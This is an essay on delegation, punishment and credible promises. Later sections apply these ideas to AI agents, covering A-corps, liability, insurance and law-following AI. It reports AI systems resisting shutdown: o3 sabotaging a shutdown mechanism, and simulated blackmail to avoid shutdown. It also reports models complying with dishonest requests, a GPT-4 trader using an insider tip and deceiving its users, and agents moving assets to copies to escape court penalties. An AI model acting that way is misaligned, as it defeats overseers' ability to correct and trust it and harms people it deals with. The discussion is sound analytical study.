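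A manager whom outsiders can punish may shield his company from blame, which makes his appointment harder for them to interpret. The company may be showing that it intends to honour a contract by putting him in charge of it, or it may be planning to break the contract and let him take the blame. If a supplier can still sue the company for the full amount, a manager who could also lose his licence gives her extra security, because his exposure adds to the company's own. But if his punishment is likely to satisfy her customers, her lawyers or a judge, it may replace the company's exposure and leave her with less protection than if the company had appointed someone nobody could punish.

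### Punishing principals who delegate

Outsiders could remove the advantage of delegating by punishing the principal equally for an unfair split, whoever chose it. In the main Zurich game, they took 4.27 points from a principal who chose the unfair split directly. If they took the same amount when an agent chose it, delegating would earn the principal 4.75 points if agents behaved as they did in the experiment, and 4.73 if every agent chose the unfair split. Choosing the fair split would earn slightly more, 4.80 points, so a principal who cared only about points would choose it.

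Vicarious liability works similarly, because it reduces what a company gains by having its newest clerk, rather than a director, break a contract. The people in these experiments followed their own sense of who deserved punishment, whereas a court has to follow the law. An exposed agent is therefore likely to protect a principal better from boycotts, bad publicity and angry voters than from a claim for damages.

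Holding principals responsible has a drawback when they delegate for good reasons. The principal in the laboratory knew as much as the agent and could guarantee a fair outcome by choosing it directly. A hospital that relies on a surgeon's judgement cannot guarantee a good result, and if patients punished it for every bad one, it might stop letting surgeons attempt risky operations that are worth trying. Outsiders can reduce this problem by asking whether the principal could have prevented the harm, but principals then have a reason to make themselves unable to prevent it.

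Outsiders sometimes intend to spare the principal. In McGillivray and Smith's model, for example, foreign governments punish a leader and not the country. The laboratory results suggest that many people would find this natural. But in that model, cooperation resumes only after the citizens remove the leader. If outsiders punish an agent but keep dealing with the principal regardless, the principal can hire another agent and do the same thing again.

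### The principal's choice of agent

No principal in these studies could choose between an exposed and an insulated agent. New York changed the rules for every mission at once, so no foreign ministry could decide whether to send someone the city could punish. Constitutions determined the immunity of the politicians Reddy and colleagues studied, and whether military patients could sue depended on their status and where they were treated. In the Zurich experiment, some principals could delegate to a person and others to a die, but none could choose between the two.

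The closest evidence comes from Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, in which 56 per cent of principals delegated when they could use a person, compared with 39 per cent when they could use only a die. They found that this difference could easily have been due to chance, though it is in the direction we would expect if principals valued a delegate who could take the blame. Some principals may also have preferred to leave a moral decision to another person, whatever the effect on punishment.

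In the earlier models, principals choose an exposed agent mainly to win outsiders' trust, but the experiment also left this out because the outsiders had no decision to make before the principal moved. Nor could the outsiders threaten an agent in advance to get a better split. A more direct test would let the principal publicly choose between two agents with the same financial interests, only one of whom the outsider could punish. The outsider would then decide whether to hand over money, and the agent would decide whether to return any. In some sessions the outsider could punish only after a broken promise, while in others the outsider could punish at will and threaten the agent first. Comparing principals' choices across these sessions would show how much they value an agent's exposure as a way to win trust, and how much the risk of extortion deters them.

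## AI systems as agents that outsiders cannot penalise

An AI agent is software, usually running on a language model, that can plan and carry out a task with little human involvement, for example by browsing websites, placing orders or agreeing prices. Like the die in the Zurich experiment, it cannot be punished, but it does not choose at random. If its developers have aligned it well, it is the closest practical equivalent to the insulated aligned agent of the earlier models.

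### Why penalties have no effect on software

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines whether the usual ways of disciplining human agents would work on AI agents. A principal can dismiss a human agent. Courts and regulators can fine him, withdraw his licence or prosecute him, and other people can damage his reputation. These measures deter him because they take away something he values.

An AI agent does not by default value money or freedom, so a fine or a prison sentence gives it no reason to behave differently. Bad publicity has no effect on a system that is indifferent to its reputation. A regulator could ban a program from a market, but the ban would deter only the principal, who would lose the use of the program. Even dismissing an AI agent can be difficult, because switching it off may be very disruptive if the principal relies on it for important work. Kolt adds that some systems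 may be capable of resisting shutdown.

The expected sanction, written s(x) earlier, is zero for software unless someone programs it in. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, whom Kolt quotes, likewise argue that a penalty can deter a robot only if its algorithm accounts for the penalty.

Kolt thinks giving AI agents human-like interests could backfire. A program that valued money might put its own earnings before the principal's, which is the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. A program that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

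Penalties are also a poor remedy for incompetence, which Kolt says is often the real problem with AI agents. A customer-service program may misstate a company's refund policy because the question is unfamiliar. Threatening the program with a penalty would not make its answers more accurate, although threatening the company might lead it to test the program more carefully.

Corporations cannot go to prison either, but they have assets, and managers who want to protect them. An AI agent has neither.

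### Who pays for what the software does

Courts and regulators therefore pursue the people and companies behind the software. They may hold the company that deploys it liable, as a Canadian tribunal did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case that *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions. Air Canada's chatbot had promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. Had the argument succeeded, the passenger's claim would have been against the chatbot, which has no assets.

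Users can face penalties too. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, report that courts have fined lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice. Developers are a third target. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, give the example of RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that the software helped landlords fix prices.

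The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, so people will be able to claim against the developer of a defective AI system for injuries and some damage to property, if the system came onto the market after 9 December 2026. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so a supplier who loses money because an AI agent broke a promise would still have to rely mainly on contract law and sue the principal.

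An aligned AI agent's promise is credible if the principal can pay the penalty for breaking it. If the principal cannot pay in full, a human negotiator's savings may cover the shortfall, but an AI agent has no savings. Using an AI agent therefore weakens a poor company's promises more than a rich company's.

It can also be hard to tell who the principal is. An AI agent may pass part of a task to other programs or hire people, and a supplier who has dealt with the third program in a chain may not know whom to sue. Kolt explains that a human agent can typically appoint a subagent only if the principal has consented or an emergency makes it impossible to ask. He thinks this rule might be adapted for AI agents, but doubts that it would solve every problem.

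### Dishonest instructions

If outsiders cannot punish an AI agent, its principal may be able to use it for dishonest tasks that a person would refuse. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Köbis and colleagues compared human and machine agents in two such tasks.

In the first task, 390 people acted as principals and wrote instructions for reporting ten die rolls. Principals earned one cent for a reported 1 and six cents for a reported 6, so they had a financial incentive to exaggerate. Another 975 people acted as agents, and each carried out four sets of instructions. An agent could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal wanted, so refusing to cheat cost money. GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, received the same instructions.

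In the second task, 695 principals earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income. A 35 per cent tax went to the Red Cross, so under-reporting took money from the charity. This time, 869 people acted as agents.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the researchers' institute, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that people complied with 42 per cent of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task and GPT-4 with 93 per cent. In the tax task, people complied with 26 per cent and GPT-4 with 61 per cent.

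The tax results show more precisely how the two kinds of agent differed when principals wanted them to declare nothing.

| Agent | Declared all the income | Declared some | Declared none |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

GPT-4 declared the full income as often as people did. When it did not, it nearly always cheated as much as the principal wanted, whereas people often compromised by declaring part of the income.

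Principals asked machines to cheat about as much as they asked people to. In the die-roll task, about a quarter of written instructions were dishonest, with no clear difference between those for people and for machines. In the tax task, principals wanted, on average, machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and people 85.0 per cent.

Principals cheated far more when they could avoid spelling out what they wanted. In two earlier studies, with 597 and 801 participants, about 95 per cent of people who reported their own die rolls were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who gave a machine an exact rule for each roll and about 15 per cent of those who could set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". An outsider who reads a principal's instructions to its software may therefore learn little, because a vague goal can lead the software to cheat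 without an explicit instruction to do so.

Köbis and colleagues also tested newer models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of fully dishonest die-roll requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the principal's instructions. A principal who wants to cheat is unlikely to add this ban, and general reminders about honesty had much less effect on the newer models. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

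### Conscience or fear

No outsider could fine or sue the human agents in these experiments either, so the results do not show that the threat of outside punishment keeps human agents honest. Refusing to cheat also reduced their pay. Köbis and colleagues attribute the refusals to moral costs, meaning the discomfort people feel when doing something they think is wrong.

This is the most likely explanation, but the experiments did not distinguish it from fear of punishment. The researchers asked the human agents in the die-roll task how guilty and responsible they felt. They did not ask whether the agents feared punishment, though they had asked principals this in the first study. Some agents may have worried about what the researchers would think of them or whether they would still be paid.

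A better test would let an outsider fine some agents for cheating but not others. Suppose 42 per cent of agents complied with dishonest requests when nobody could fine them, and 20 per cent complied when somebody could. The 22-percentage-point difference would measure the effect of the fine. The 58 per cent who refused even when nobody could fine them would have had other reasons.

A person whom outsiders cannot punish may still have scruples about breaking a deal. Such a person can therefore be more trustworthy than the unpunishable aligned agent in the one-shot game, who always breaks a deal when doing so benefits the principal. Outsiders may lose the protection of those scruples when software replaces such people.

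For example, the supplier described earlier needs at least a 60 per cent chance that the agent will honour the deal. If every principal asked its agent to break the deal, and agents obeyed as often as they fully complied in the tax task, she would deal with a person but not with GPT-4. If only a quarter of principals asked, she would deal with either.

In another study by Köbis and colleagues, principals saw how various agents had reported past die rolls and preferred the dishonest ones. They were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

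### Whom outsiders blame when a machine acts

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment with artificial agents, which suggests that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. The Zurich experiment gave reason to expect that outsiders who cannot punish a machine might instead punish its principal more, because outsiders there punished the principal more when a die produced the unfair split than when a human agent did.

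This may be because a program that performs a task looks more responsible for the outcome than a die does. If so, delegating to software would protect principals from blame more as software came to seem more like a person.

Leib and colleagues found that people who followed selfish advice from an AI system were punished no differently from those who followed selfish advice from a person, although they were considered more responsible. Participants could pay to punish real decision-makers who had received advice from a person, an AI system or no one. They punished selfish decisions less if the advice had been selfish and more if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. The decision-makers still made the final choice themselves, so the experiment is better evidence about advice than about delegation.

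In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated blame in scenarios about hacking banks. In one version, an AI system told a person to make money and the person decided to do it by hacking. The person's average blame rating was about 94 and the AI system's was about 25. When the person had less freedom, the AI system's rating rose to 57, but the person's was still about 87. In the versions where one party set the goal and the other chose the method, whoever did the hacking received more blame, whether human or AI.

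A company that gives an AI agent a goal and lets it choose the method might therefore escape some of the blame. But these ratings were of hypothetical events, and people may behave differently when they have to pay to punish someone.

Blaming software deters nobody. Suppose customers would normally make a company lose 13.3 for breaking a deal, but think its agent deserves 40 per cent of the blame. If the agent is a person, they take 5.3 from him and 8 from the company. An aligned agent counts both losses, so the promise to keep the deal is still credible. If the agent is a program, only the company's loss of 8 remains. This provides deterrence of 3.6, which is less than the gain of 6 from breaking the deal. A court can avoid this problem by making the company pay the full amount, but customers who organise a boycott may not impose the full loss.

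### Threats against the people behind the machine

An AI agent has no career, savings or family for an outsider to threaten. Like the insulated manager in the earlier debt example, an aligned AI agent would ignore threats against itself but could still give in to threats against the company.

Outsiders who cannot penalise an AI system can still threaten the people who control it. If a government used an AI system to award building contracts, a criminal group could not bribe or frighten the system, but it could try both on an engineer able to change the system's instructions. The system therefore protects the government from threats only if no employee can change its decisions alone. Requiring several people to approve each change would help.

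An AI agent that does not respond to threats may still be open to persuasion. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, and Desai and Riedl note that people convinced it to sell items at a loss. Outsiders may also be more willing to cheat a machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, cite an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when interacting with a machine instead of a person. A principal that uses an AI agent to avoid extortion may therefore lose more to ordinary cheating.

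Software can also carry out threats that an aligned agent would not. An aligned agent would not sue over a debt that cost more to recover than it was worth, but a simpler program that sues every late payer would. A customer who knew the company could not stop the program would therefore pay. However, the program would also sue a customer whose bank had delayed the payment by mistake, and the company would lose money on every such case.

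### Promises that outsiders can inspect

An AI agent has nothing of its own to lose, but its principal may be able to show outsiders how it will behave. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines how advanced AI systems might make credible commitments to each other. One idea is for each system to read the other's code.

Suppose two principals play Myerson's game once, each using a program that can read the other program before moving. Both use the same program, which is friendly if the other program is identical to it and aggressive otherwise. Both programs are therefore friendly, and each principal earns 30. A principal might switch to an always-aggressive program in the hope of earning 50, but the other program would detect the difference and be aggressive too. Both principals would then earn 20, so neither has a reason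 to switch. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

No court or punishment is necessary here, but each program must be able to understand the other. This is difficult with modern AI systems, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training. Leskelä compares the problem to neuroscience, where researchers have mapped the connections between a worm's 302 neurons but still cannot explain most of what those neurons do.

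Inspection can also miss things outside the code. Leskelä points out that a system might secretly change its surroundings before letting others inspect its code. A more capable system might also hide its intentions from a less capable one.

Leskelä considers having the parties build a much more capable system together to check whether each intended to keep its promises. This system would not have to punish anyone, but it might need so much computing power that it would cost more than the deals were worth. A cheaper possibility is a chain of trust. If system A can verify B because they share components, and B can verify C because of their history together, A and C may be able to make agreements through B.

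In an ordinary deal, a supplier does not have to predict everything a buyer's software will do if she knows that it cannot cancel an order after she has sent the goods. Desai and Riedl favour such limits over incentives and penalties, and emphasise application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which one program sends requests to another. The supplier's server could accept orders through its API but offer no way to cancel them after dispatch.

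Kolt is more pessimistic about controlling AI agents, partly because they may act too fast and on too large a scale for people to monitor. Desai and Riedl reply that software could be easier to monitor than people. They are probably right about simple acts such as placing an order, since a computer can record and check every one. But no API can enforce a promise to make one's best efforts, which is also the kind of promise courts find hardest to judge.

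Technical limits also fail if the principal can get around them. The buyer's software may be unable to cancel the order, but the buyer could still tell its bank to stop the payment. The buyer could also show the supplier one version of the software and use another when the promise is due. Replacing a human negotiator takes time and may attract attention, whereas replacing a program can take seconds. The supplier therefore needs to know which version is running both when she signs the contract and when the promise is due.

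If the outsider could verify an AI agent's objective, the agent could make credible promises more cheaply than a human. Suppose a developer writes a penalty of 7 for breaking a deal into the agent's objective. Breaking the deal would gain the principal only 6, so the agent keeps it. The penalty involves no payment and never applies to an agent that kept its promise, so the principal does not have to compensate the agent for the risk of wrongful sanctions. The principal keeps the full 10 from the deal, instead of the 9.33 it would keep with a human agent whom outsiders can punish.

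The developer could also make the penalty depend only on breach, so that no outsider could use it as a threat. But the notional penalty would not compensate the supplier if something went wrong, and the principal would want to delete it as soon as the supplier had delivered.

Some experimental evidence suggests that machines can help people commit themselves. Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied a game in which group members risk losing their money if they contribute too little to a common fund. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants delegated their moves to artificial agents. One explanation is that choosing an agent in advance removes the temptation to change course during the game. A company, however, might secretly replace its agent partway through, which participants in this game could not do.

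### Deciding how far to trust an AI agent

Research on when to delegate to AI systems mostly leaves out how outsiders respond to the choice of agent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) bases the decision on how closely the agent's values match the principal's, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions are available to it. The paper finds that a principal should let an agent decide everything only if the agent is almost perfectly aligned and the principal trusts its beliefs completely. For a particular kind of decision, a less aligned agent may be good enough if it knows more or can do more.

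In one example, a principal must bet on which of two equally likely states is true, and wins or loses 1. If it bets on its own, its expected payoff is 0. An agent with the same values assigns 80 per cent probability to the first state when that state is true, and 90 per cent to the second when that one is true. The agent therefore always bets correctly, so the principal's expected payoff from delegating is 1.

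Outsiders could affect an agent's reach in this framework, because Herrmann and colleagues allow an agent to face different decisions from those its principal would face. If suppliers distrust an agent they cannot punish, they will make it fewer offers. Suppose an AI agent's skill makes each deal worth 12 to the principal, while each deal by a human agent whom suppliers can punish brings in 9.33 after his wage. If every supplier will deal with the human, the AI agent is the better choice only if at least 78 per cent of suppliers will deal with it.

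In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a principal that does not know whether its AI system is aligned. The system decides which patients to treat. A treatment is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms. The principal can limit the information the system receives and fix the share of patients it treats.

Suppose treatment would help 30 per cent of patients in a group. Without the system, the hospital's best choice is to treat nobody. The table shows the average payoff per patient under two different limits on the system's information.

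| What the system can find out | Share treated | Payoff if aligned | Payoff if misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly who will benefit | 30% | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Who is certain to benefit, but nobody's chance is below 20% | 12.5% | 0.125 | −0.075 |

With full information, an aligned system treats only patients who will benefit, and a misaligned one treats only patients who won't. Under the limit in the second row, an aligned system can still find patients who are certain to benefit, but a misaligned one cannot find patients who are certain to be harmed. The hospital's possible gain is smaller, but it risks only 0.6 for each 1 it might gain, instead of 1. Fudenberg and Liang find that, for patients unlikely to benefit, the principal should never limit how well the system can identify successes, but may want to limit how well it can identify failures.

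If the hospital knew that its system was aligned, it would have no reason in this model to limit the system's information. But if the hospital has made promises to outsiders, it might still want to limit what the system can do. Suppose an insurer agrees to a high fee per operation because the hospital promises to operate on no more than 30 per cent of patients. Once they have settled the fee, the hospital would profit from operating on more, and an aligned system would help it do so. A fixed treatment rate that the insurer can check would prevent this.

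## Proposals to make AI agents answerable to outsiders

There are two main proposals for dealing with AI agents that penalties cannot deter. One is to give the agents something to lose, so that courts and trading partners can deter them much as they deter companies. The other is to build agents that obey the law even when they would lose nothing by breaking it.

Both can be added to the one-shot game, in which an aligned agent keeps a promise if (p − q)s ≥ g. Let s now be the total loss the agent takes into account, whether a court takes the money from the principal or from assets set aside for the agent. Let c be the weight that the agent's training gives to keeping the promise for its own sake. The agent keeps the promise if

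(p − q)s + c ≥ g.

Suppose the gain from breach is still 6, and a court can take at most 8 from the principal. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | p | q | s | c | (p − q)s + c | Does the agent keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.05 | 8 | 0 | 3.6 | No |
| Set aside another 6 for the court to take | 0.5 | 0.05 | 14 | 0 | 6.3 | Yes |
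| Make breaches easier to trace | 0.9 | 0.05 | 8 | 0 | 6.8 | Yes |
| Eliminate wrongful sanctions | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4.0 | No |
| Train the agent to keep promises | 0.5 | 0.05 | 8 | 3 | 6.6 | Yes |

### The Algorithmic Corporation

A court has to know which AI agent did something before it can penalise anyone for it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an AI system speed up a slow internet connection. The system starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI calls because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

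Arbel and colleagues want the law to trace every AI action to a person, and to group together AI systems that pursue the same goals so that a penalty reaches the ones that caused the harm. They argue that penalising people alone won't be enough, because the people who deploy AI agents often cannot foresee or monitor what the agents do. If a shop assistant commits a murder, punishing only the employer would do little good, since only the assistant knew about the plan.

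One proposal is a new kind of company, the *Algorithmic Corporation* or A-corp. AI systems run it, and its human owners must publicly register their ownership. Like an ordinary company, it can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

An A-corp acts through a cryptographic key, a secret code that lets others check who authorised an action. The AI manager that holds the key can give other programs limited permissions. One program might be allowed to view network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A supplier's computer could check these permissions against a public registry in a fraction of a second. Anything a program does with valid permission counts as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp cannot avoid liability by blaming the program.

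Arbel and colleagues then argue that AI managers would try to avoid having to pay damages. An AI agent needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and a court that awards damages against it takes some of these away. The manager therefore has reason to obey the law and to share control only with systems that pursue the same goals. If it trusts the wrong systems, they will spend the company's money on other things until the company can no longer afford to run. The A-corps that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals, which courts can deter even if none of the AI systems cares about the law.

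The registry's main effect in the one-shot game is to raise p. Suppose a supplier without it could trace a breach to someone she can sue only one time in ten. With q at 0.05, the sanction would have to be 120 to secure the promise, compared with 13.3 when p is 0.5. But the rule about permissions could also raise q, because a company might have to pay for what a rogue program did even if its manager tried to keep the promise.

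### Whose money is at stake

If the AI agent is aligned with the A-corp's owner, giving the A-corp its own property adds little deterrence, because a court could deter the agent just as well by taking money from the owner.

The A-corp could even make promises less credible. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners can normally lose only what they have invested. A rich owner could put 5 into the company and keep the rest of her wealth safe from the supplier's claims, so the deterrent would be only 2.25. If she used the same software without a company, the supplier could sue her for the full amount.

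Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay personally if a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud. An owner who orders a wrongful act or negligently creates a harmful system can also be liable. They think limited liability would encourage people to register, and they would reconsider it if experience showed that owners should pay more. They add that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented does not deter anyone. This is a good argument about accidents, but it does not apply when an aligned agent breaks a contract for profit, because its principal could have prevented the breach.

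A supplier could protect herself by checking how much capital an A-corp has before she signs, but she would also need to know that the money will still be there if the company breaks the deal. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that owners might withdraw all the assets and close a company whose AI managers had goals of their own. An owner could do the same after a supplier had delivered, though courts can sometimes recover assets that a debtor moved to avoid paying.

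### Copies and agents with nothing to lose

A penalty deters an AI agent only if it makes the agent's goals harder to achieve. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are satisfied when either one gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the blame, and may give her own money to Betty so that no court can seize it.

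Copies of an AI agent could do the same. Suppose an A-corp with assets of 20 breaks a deal, then transfers 15 to another A-corp run by a copy with the same goal. If the court can take only the remaining 5, the first A-corp may fail, but the copy can keep pursuing their goal with the other 15.

An agent may also finish its task before the penalty arrives. If a program's only goal is to sell a warehouse's stock by Friday, it has no reason to avoid a court order that would empty its account in November, whereas an aligned program would have one because its owner would lose the money.

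Arbel and colleagues reply that a new copy has no resources. Each A-corp would cost money to register and fund, and an agent that shared its assets with a copy would have less for itself. An unregistered copy would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. These are good reasons to think an agent could not easily start again with nothing, but they don't apply to a copy that already runs a well-funded A-corp. A court would have to treat the two companies as one. Public ownership records would help if both had the same owner, but otherwise the court would have to discover that the two agents shared a goal.

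Voluntary registration would also leave gaps. People injured in accidents do not choose who injures them, and some customers prefer to deal anonymously. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose eventually requiring AI agents that act in public to use A-corps, and requiring businesses to check the agents' credentials, much as banks must check who their customers are.

Outsiders could also refuse to deal with agents that lack a certificate. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose this for agents that use people's accounts on online platforms. A platform would have to admit an agent that met standards for security, auditing and user control, but could exclude one that didn't. A copy of an excluded agent could not easily get in, because it would need a certificate too.

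Certification would also limit what platforms can demand. In Zhang and Xu's model, a platform that can exclude any agent waits until users and developers have invested in automation, then demands a share of the value. Users and developers foresee this and invest less. An outsider who can punish agents at whim poses the same danger, and certification reduces it by making exclusion depend on how the agent behaves.

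### Conflict with the principal and resistance to shutdown

A-corps could create both problems that Kolt foresaw in programs with human-like interests: putting their own earnings first and resisting being switched off. If an owner wanted to close a profitable A-corp, its AI managers might try to stop her because they would need its money and computing power for their own goals.

Some current models resist shutdown in tests. Arbel and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that had already resisted did so more often. In other simulations, AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown.

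Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps do not require anyone to make AI systems value money. A system with any long-term goal needs resources, so a badly aligned one would seek them anyway, probably in less visible ways. If it could earn and spend money legally, it would have less reason to break the rules, and other A-corps that profited from orderly trade would have reason to help stop it from breaking them. An agent whose goals depended on its company might also accept the loss of one copy as long as the company survived.

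They concede that this is not a complete solution, since individual copies might still care about their own survival. An agent that cared about the company instead would still have reason to resist the company being closed. A principal whose AI agent has no goals of its own would therefore take a risk by training it to protect the company's assets for their own sake. Outsiders could also threaten those assets with false lawsuits, as they can threaten an exposed person's savings.

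Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners could pay AI managers a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's assets on their own goals. This might improve the behaviour of an agent with its own projects, but an aligned agent has none and so does not need a salary.

### Contract rights and the arrest of software

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein proposed giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs, mainly to avoid violent conflict between people and AI systems with different goals. If people could switch off or retrain such a system at any time, it would have little reason to trust any bargain with them, and each side might attack before the other did. With enforceable contracts, both sides could gain from repeated trade and would lose that trade by attacking.

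This is the logic of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it requires both sides to care enough about future trade. It is less convincing if one side expects to become powerful enough to do without the other. It is also of little use to a principal whose agent already shares its goals, because the two have no conflict to settle.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate. An AI agent could make contracts and face sanctions without being able to vote, and without anyone having to decide whether it is conscious. They are particularly interested in agents that earn enough to pay for their own servers and could keep running after their owners die.

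Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. Their precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and, if the owner does not appear and settle the claim, sell it to pay what is owed. This is useful when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

Seizing an agent's funds is more promising than arresting its software. A ship is expensive and can be in only one place, so its owner will often pay to get it back. Software can usually be copied at almost no cost, so the arrest of one copy may not deprive anyone of much. Seizing an agent's money could compensate its victims even if the agent had no living owner, but it would deter the agent only if the agent needed the money to achieve its goals.

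### Collateral and insurance

A deposit would prevent an AI agent's owner from withdrawing its payment before a deal was complete. *The Agent Economy* (Minghui Xu, 2026) proposes that AI agents trade using smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold money and release it when certain conditions are met. For example, if one agent paid another for a computation, the contract would release the payment once it had verified a proof that the work was done.

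A smart contract could also hold a deposit that the agent would lose by breaking a promise. If the contract detected 95 per cent of breaches and wrongly kept only 1 per cent of honest agents' deposits, a deposit of 6.4 would be enough in the one-shot game. An honest agent would lose about 0.06 on average to errors, plus whatever the deposit could have earned elsewhere. But people would still have to settle disputes over vaguer promises, such as a promise to make best efforts, and they would make more mistakes.

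Xu notes that AI agents start without assets and proposes that they stake their reputations instead. Each agent would have a public score based on its past work, which would fall if it defaulted. Suppose a good score adds 2 to the profit from each deal, and an agent with a new identity needs five deals to earn a good score. An agent that lost its score would then lose 10 in profit, which is enough to deter a breach worth 6 if the system detected most breaches.

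This would not work if the principal planned to leave the market after the current deal. Xu also proposes separate scores for different kinds of work, because an agent may be good at checking code but bad at writing. Customers would learn more from separate scores, but an agent that cheated in one kind of work could keep its good reputation in the others.

Arbel and colleagues think A-corps should probably avoid blockchains. A-corps are supposed to show courts who owns them, and many blockchain systems aim to let people trade anonymously and without government involvement.

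Insurance could protect suppliers without a deposit for every deal. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for some robots and a possible future status as "electronic persons". Compulsory insurance would encourage good conduct only if insurers could base premiums on each agent's risk, as Shavell found for people.

For example, suppose a supplier gains 4 from an honoured deal and loses 6 from a broken one, while the principal gains 10 from honouring the deal and 16 from breaking it. An insurer promises to pay the supplier 10 after a breach, so she ends up with 4 either way. If the insurer can tell which programs will break deals, then, ignoring its own costs, it charges the principal 10 to insure a program that always breaks them and nothing to insure one that never does. The principal is left with 6 if it uses the first program and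 10 if it uses the second, so it chooses the program that never breaks deals.

If the insurer cannot tell the programs apart, it has to charge the same premium for both. The principal then gains 6 by choosing the program that breaks its promises. Every principal does this, so the premium rises to 10 and each principal ends up with 6. The supplier is protected, but the principal loses the benefit of making a credible promise.

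An insurer might find software easier to assess than people, because it can run a program through thousands of simulated deals before setting a premium. The insurer would need to repeat the tests whenever the principal changed the program.

### Do AI agents respond to sanctions?

Little direct evidence shows that penalties deter AI agents. Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation that lets readers vary the legal incentives facing a language model and see how its choices change, but their article reports no results from it. In an earlier experiment, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trader with an illegal insider tip (*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, 2023). The model was less likely to use the tip when told the risk of being caught was higher.

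This suggests that language models can take account of penalties they read about. It doesn't show that imposing a real penalty on an AI agent would change what the agent, its copies or later versions did next. The model may also have been imitating how people in its training data react to the risk of being caught.

Researchers could design a better test from the one-shot game. They could tell an agent that breaking a deal would gain its principal 6, that courts punish half of all breaches, and that they wrongly punish one honest agent in 20, then vary the size of the sanction. An agent that weighed the consequences should break the deal when the sanction was 10 and keep it when the sanction was 20. It should also break the deal if courts punished honest agents as often as dishonest ones, however large the sanction. If the agent kept its promise with no sanction, something other than deterrence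 would explain its behavior.

Recent laws have not tested these proposals in practice either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act cover some risks from AI conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, but they place duties on developers, not on AI systems. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that make decisions through software, which Arbel and colleagues regard as a step towards A-corps. Idaho and Utah prohibit legal personhood for AI, but A-corps might still be possible there because the company would be the legal person.

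### Building agents to obey the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want developers to build agents that serve their principals but refuse to break the law for them. They would give AI agents legal duties but no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate each law into computer code, as earlier scholars often imagined, because language models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability. Future agents could also look up changes in the law and consult lawyers about hard cases. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws on the rules for human agents to argue, similarly, that developers should train AI agents to be loyal except when an action would violate the law.

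O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law when doing so would benefit their principals. Like the insulated aligned agent in the earlier models, a henchman avoids wrongs that would probably hurt its principal more than they help. A law-following agent has a large c for illegal acts, so it refuses to commit them even when the expected penalty is small.

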